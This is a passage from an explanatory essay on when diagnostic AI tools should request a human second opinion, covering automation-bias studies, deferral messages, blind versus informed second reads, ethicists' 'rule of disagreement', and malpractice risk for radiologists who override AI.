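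In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, only four of the 65 radiologists (6.2%) said they looked less carefully after the software found no bleed. None of the four was a specialist in brain imaging. The survey offers only weak reassurance, since people may not notice they are looking less carefully, or may not want to admit it.

Agreement rates don't show whether people rely on the software either. In the study of lung clots, radiologists agreed with the software on 97% of scans where it reported no clot and 84% where it reported one. The researchers interpret the gap as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But a gap would appear even if radiologists ignored the software, because most scans show no clot. According to averages the study cites, such systems find 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. If the software performed at those rates and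 one scan in ten showed a clot, a perfect radiologist who never looked at its answers would agree with about 98% of its negative results and 41% of its positive ones.

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which a tool openly withheld its answer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive lung disease or any combination of them. Clinicians treated three patients without AI, then six with it, seeing either all of its predictions or only some. For each withheld prediction, they saw the message "the model defers to you". The table covers the conditions that the AI predicted incorrectly, along with the few that it predicted correctly but the system also withheld.

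| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians seem to have taken "defers" to mean that the condition was probably absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The researchers also suggest that the conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, so experience may help. But that comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older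 and more often physicians. Tiredness may also explain part of the difference between cases with and without AI, because the cases without AI always came first.

A similar message improved accuracy in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021). In that study, 198 people looked for animals in 80 wildlife photographs on which an AI had deferred. They were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers think people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult. Here the AI withheld its only prediction about each photograph, whereas the clinicians saw predictions for some conditions and not others. A prediction missing from a list may be easier to mistake for a "no" than a message that the AI has deferred on the whole image.

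Neither experiment tested a tool that keeps its answer on the screen and makes no request. The photographs without a message come closest, but people had no reason to read those as approved. A hospital could test this by randomly varying whether radiologists see nothing on unflagged cases or a sentence such as "a colleague would disagree on about 4 in 100 cases like this", then comparing reading times and errors. Detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 cases in each group, so it might be more practical to start with a simulation that has more errors planted among the cases.

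A tool may also fail to request a second opinion for reasons unrelated to the case. In the survey, several radiologists complained that the software's result arrived too late or not at all. If a tool raises its threshold on a busy afternoon, an unflagged case can be more doubtful than one from that morning, though the two look the same on the screen. The screen should at least distinguish "below the threshold", "no reader available" and "not yet analysed".

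### Should the second reader see the first answer?

A colleague who sees the first answer may drift towards it instead of judging the image independently. In the wildlife experiment, showing people the AI's answer without saying that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the AI was right but lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong. The AI's answer shifted their judgement more often when they were unsure (11.6% of the time, against 4.5% when they were confident). People also tended to find the same photographs difficult as the AI did, so its wrong answers reached them when they were easiest to sway, on the kind of difficult case for which a tool requests a second opinion.

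Suppose a tool requests second opinions on 100 cases, and the first answer is right in 60 of them. A colleague who doesn't see the first answer is right 80% of the time, whether or not the first answer is right. If he sees the first answer, he adopts it in a quarter of the cases where he would have disagreed.

| | Colleague reads blind | Colleague sees the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers that he contradicts | 32 | 24 |
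| Right first answers that he contradicts | 12 | 9 |
| Cases on which he agrees | 56 | 67 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 86% | 76% |

Second opinions given after seeing the first answer agree with it more often, but that agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The radiologist would get more reassurance while more of her mistakes went uncorrected.

This assumes that the colleague gives way equally often to right and wrong answers. If the first reader has pointed to a faint fracture that he overlooked, seeing her answer will improve his. It may also save time, since he can go straight to the relevant part of the image. A hospital can get some of both benefits by having him record his own reading before he sees hers. Participants in the studies by Cabitza and colleagues recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, but most kept their first answer when the AI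 contradicted it. Committing early may therefore protect independence but also make people somewhat stubborn.

The wording of the request can also affect the second opinion. "The AI and Dr Lee disagree about this fracture" tells the colleague there is a dispute and invites him to take sides, which could be awkward if Dr Lee is his supervisor. He could instead be asked "Is there a fracture in this wrist?", which doesn't reveal either answer. The chest X-ray display tested on the Vietnamese records would ask its second reader this kind of question. But naming a fracture still draws attention to it, and the colleague may guess that someone has seen one. "Please report this X-ray" is more neutral, but he would take longer to answer and might not address the finding in doubt.

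A neutral question can still tell a colleague that the case is difficult. The wildlife experiment suggests that knowing this can improve attention, and the colleague still doesn't know what anyone else thinks of the case. Random audits are an exception, since they only work if the colleague doesn't know why he received the case. The wildlife results came from an AI's answers and from volunteers recruited online, so a hospital should test the different wordings on its own readers.

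The mix of cases sent to a colleague can also affect how accurately he judges them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that systems trained to defer can send people a lopsided selection. On chest X-rays, three such systems deferred about 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People recognised 72% of smooth galaxies when half the pictures showed them, but only 62% when 90% did. They also recognised a smaller share of non-smooth galaxies when those were in the majority.

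Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expect a mixture and begin to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times, as students do in a multiple-choice test. As evidence, they report that people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong. But this would happen even if people judged each picture separately. When 90% of the pictures are smooth, a long run of identical answers is nearly always a run of "smooth", and the "non-smooth" that ends it is more likely to be a mistake. The explanation is therefore uncertain, but the drop in accuracy is still a concern. A colleague who is asked almost only about harmless scars might start calling some of them tumours. Radiologists in screening are used to mostly normal images, so they may be less vulnerable than people new to a task. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning readers that the mix may be uneven.

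### Asking after a disagreement or before one

Ethicists have debated a simpler rule that requires no prediction. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement" for diagnostic AI. If the physician and the AI agree, the physician's judgement stands. If they disagree, the physician consults a second human. They argue that a physician who overrides or adopts an opposing view has a heavier burden of justifying the decision, which a colleague can help to meet.

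This rule has advantages over a threshold on predicted disagreement. It needs no training data or calibration, and the radiologist can see the reason for the request, because there is an actual difference of opinion to settle. A prediction that experts would disagree gives her no reason to think she is wrong, and it may lead the tool to send a colleague a case on which nobody disagrees.

Jongsma and Sand object in *Agree to disagree* that a physician who agrees with the AI needs good grounds as much as one who disagrees, and that the agreement itself may not provide them. The objection matters in practice because experiments on reliance show that people often agree with an AI after it has influenced them. Like the display tested on the Vietnamese records, the rule does not call for a second opinion when a radiologist accepts a wrong mark.

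The rule could become weaker as people rely on a tool more. For every 100 clots that the lung software reported, the rule would have required a second human about 30 times in the first year but only 12 in the second. This drop would have avoided unnecessary work if radiologists had learned when the software was right, but if they had begun to defer to it too readily, they would have received fewer second opinions when they needed more.

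In a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel warn of a version of this problem, in which a physician who sees the machine's diagnosis first could construct a matching one. Their remedies are an appeal to the physician's ethics and software that only reacts to a diagnosis the physician has already made. The second remedy is much more dependable, but it requires the radiologist to commit to an answer on every case before she gets any help. It also can't catch an error that she and the AI both make independently.

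Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, look for an approach that goes "beyond opposition" between clinicians and AI. Another criticism of the rule is that the response to a disagreement should depend on its type. Suppose the tool marks a shadow as a tumour. If the radiologist can see that it is a button on the patient's shirt, she can dismiss the mark immediately. If she knows from the patient's records that it is an old scar, the tool lacks information that a colleague without the records would also lack. But if she and the tool interpret the same ambiguous shadow differently, a colleague's judgement could help. A rule that sent all three cases to a colleague would waste much of his time, since most differences between software and radiologists can be as trivial as the button.

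Asking for a second opinion when a model predicts that experts would disagree can catch doubtful cases on which the radiologist and the tool agree. It can also skip obvious false alarms, if the model has learned that experts reject them unanimously. Both advantages require a model that is accurate enough and predicts what independent experts would say. A model trained to predict when radiologists override a tool whose output they can already see would learn their habit of deferring to it, and would then repeat the main weakness of asking only when the radiologist and the tool disagree.

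The two approaches are compatible. A hospital could ask a colleague to settle serious disagreements that remain after the radiologist has looked again, and use predicted disagreement among experts to choose which of the cases where she and the tool agree should also get a second opinion. When she and the tool agree, the request needs a more careful explanation, such as "Experts often differ on images like this," because a prediction of disagreement does not justify telling her "your answer may be wrong."

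### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

Fear of a lawsuit may change how radiologists respond to a tool. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes two simulated malpractice cases, reported by Axios on 23 November, in which a radiologist missed something the AI had flagged. Mock jurors sided with the plaintiff 72.9% of the time when the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, and 78.7% of the time when the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. Both rates were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

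The jurors knew that the AI had been right in these cases, which the radiologist could not have known. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made errors, which suggests that they otherwise treated its flag as stronger evidence than it was. A hospital that records its tool's false-alarm rate would therefore have useful evidence in court and a better basis for setting thresholds.

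In the survey on brain bleeds, 32.3% of radiologists said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. Michael Bernstein of Brown University, who led the jury research, worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

Doctors could also ask for second opinions to protect themselves. Bernstein and his colleagues found that double-checking an AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, and asking a colleague is an obvious way to double-check. If the threat of a lawsuit makes a radiologist treat an error as twice as bad, the threshold for asking in the first cost example falls from 10% to 5%. The extra requests would protect her but take up time that her colleagues might better spend on other patients.

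The mock cases involved an AI that flagged a disease, so they don't show how jurors would treat an AI that predicted disagreement. Suppose a tool estimated an 8% chance that a colleague would disagree, didn't request a second opinion because the threshold was 10%, and the patient's cancer was missed. A lawyer could present the 8% as a warning that the hospital ignored. The hospital could reply that it had set the threshold in advance, based on evidence about where second opinions help most, but that might not persuade a jury that had just heard about a patient's death.
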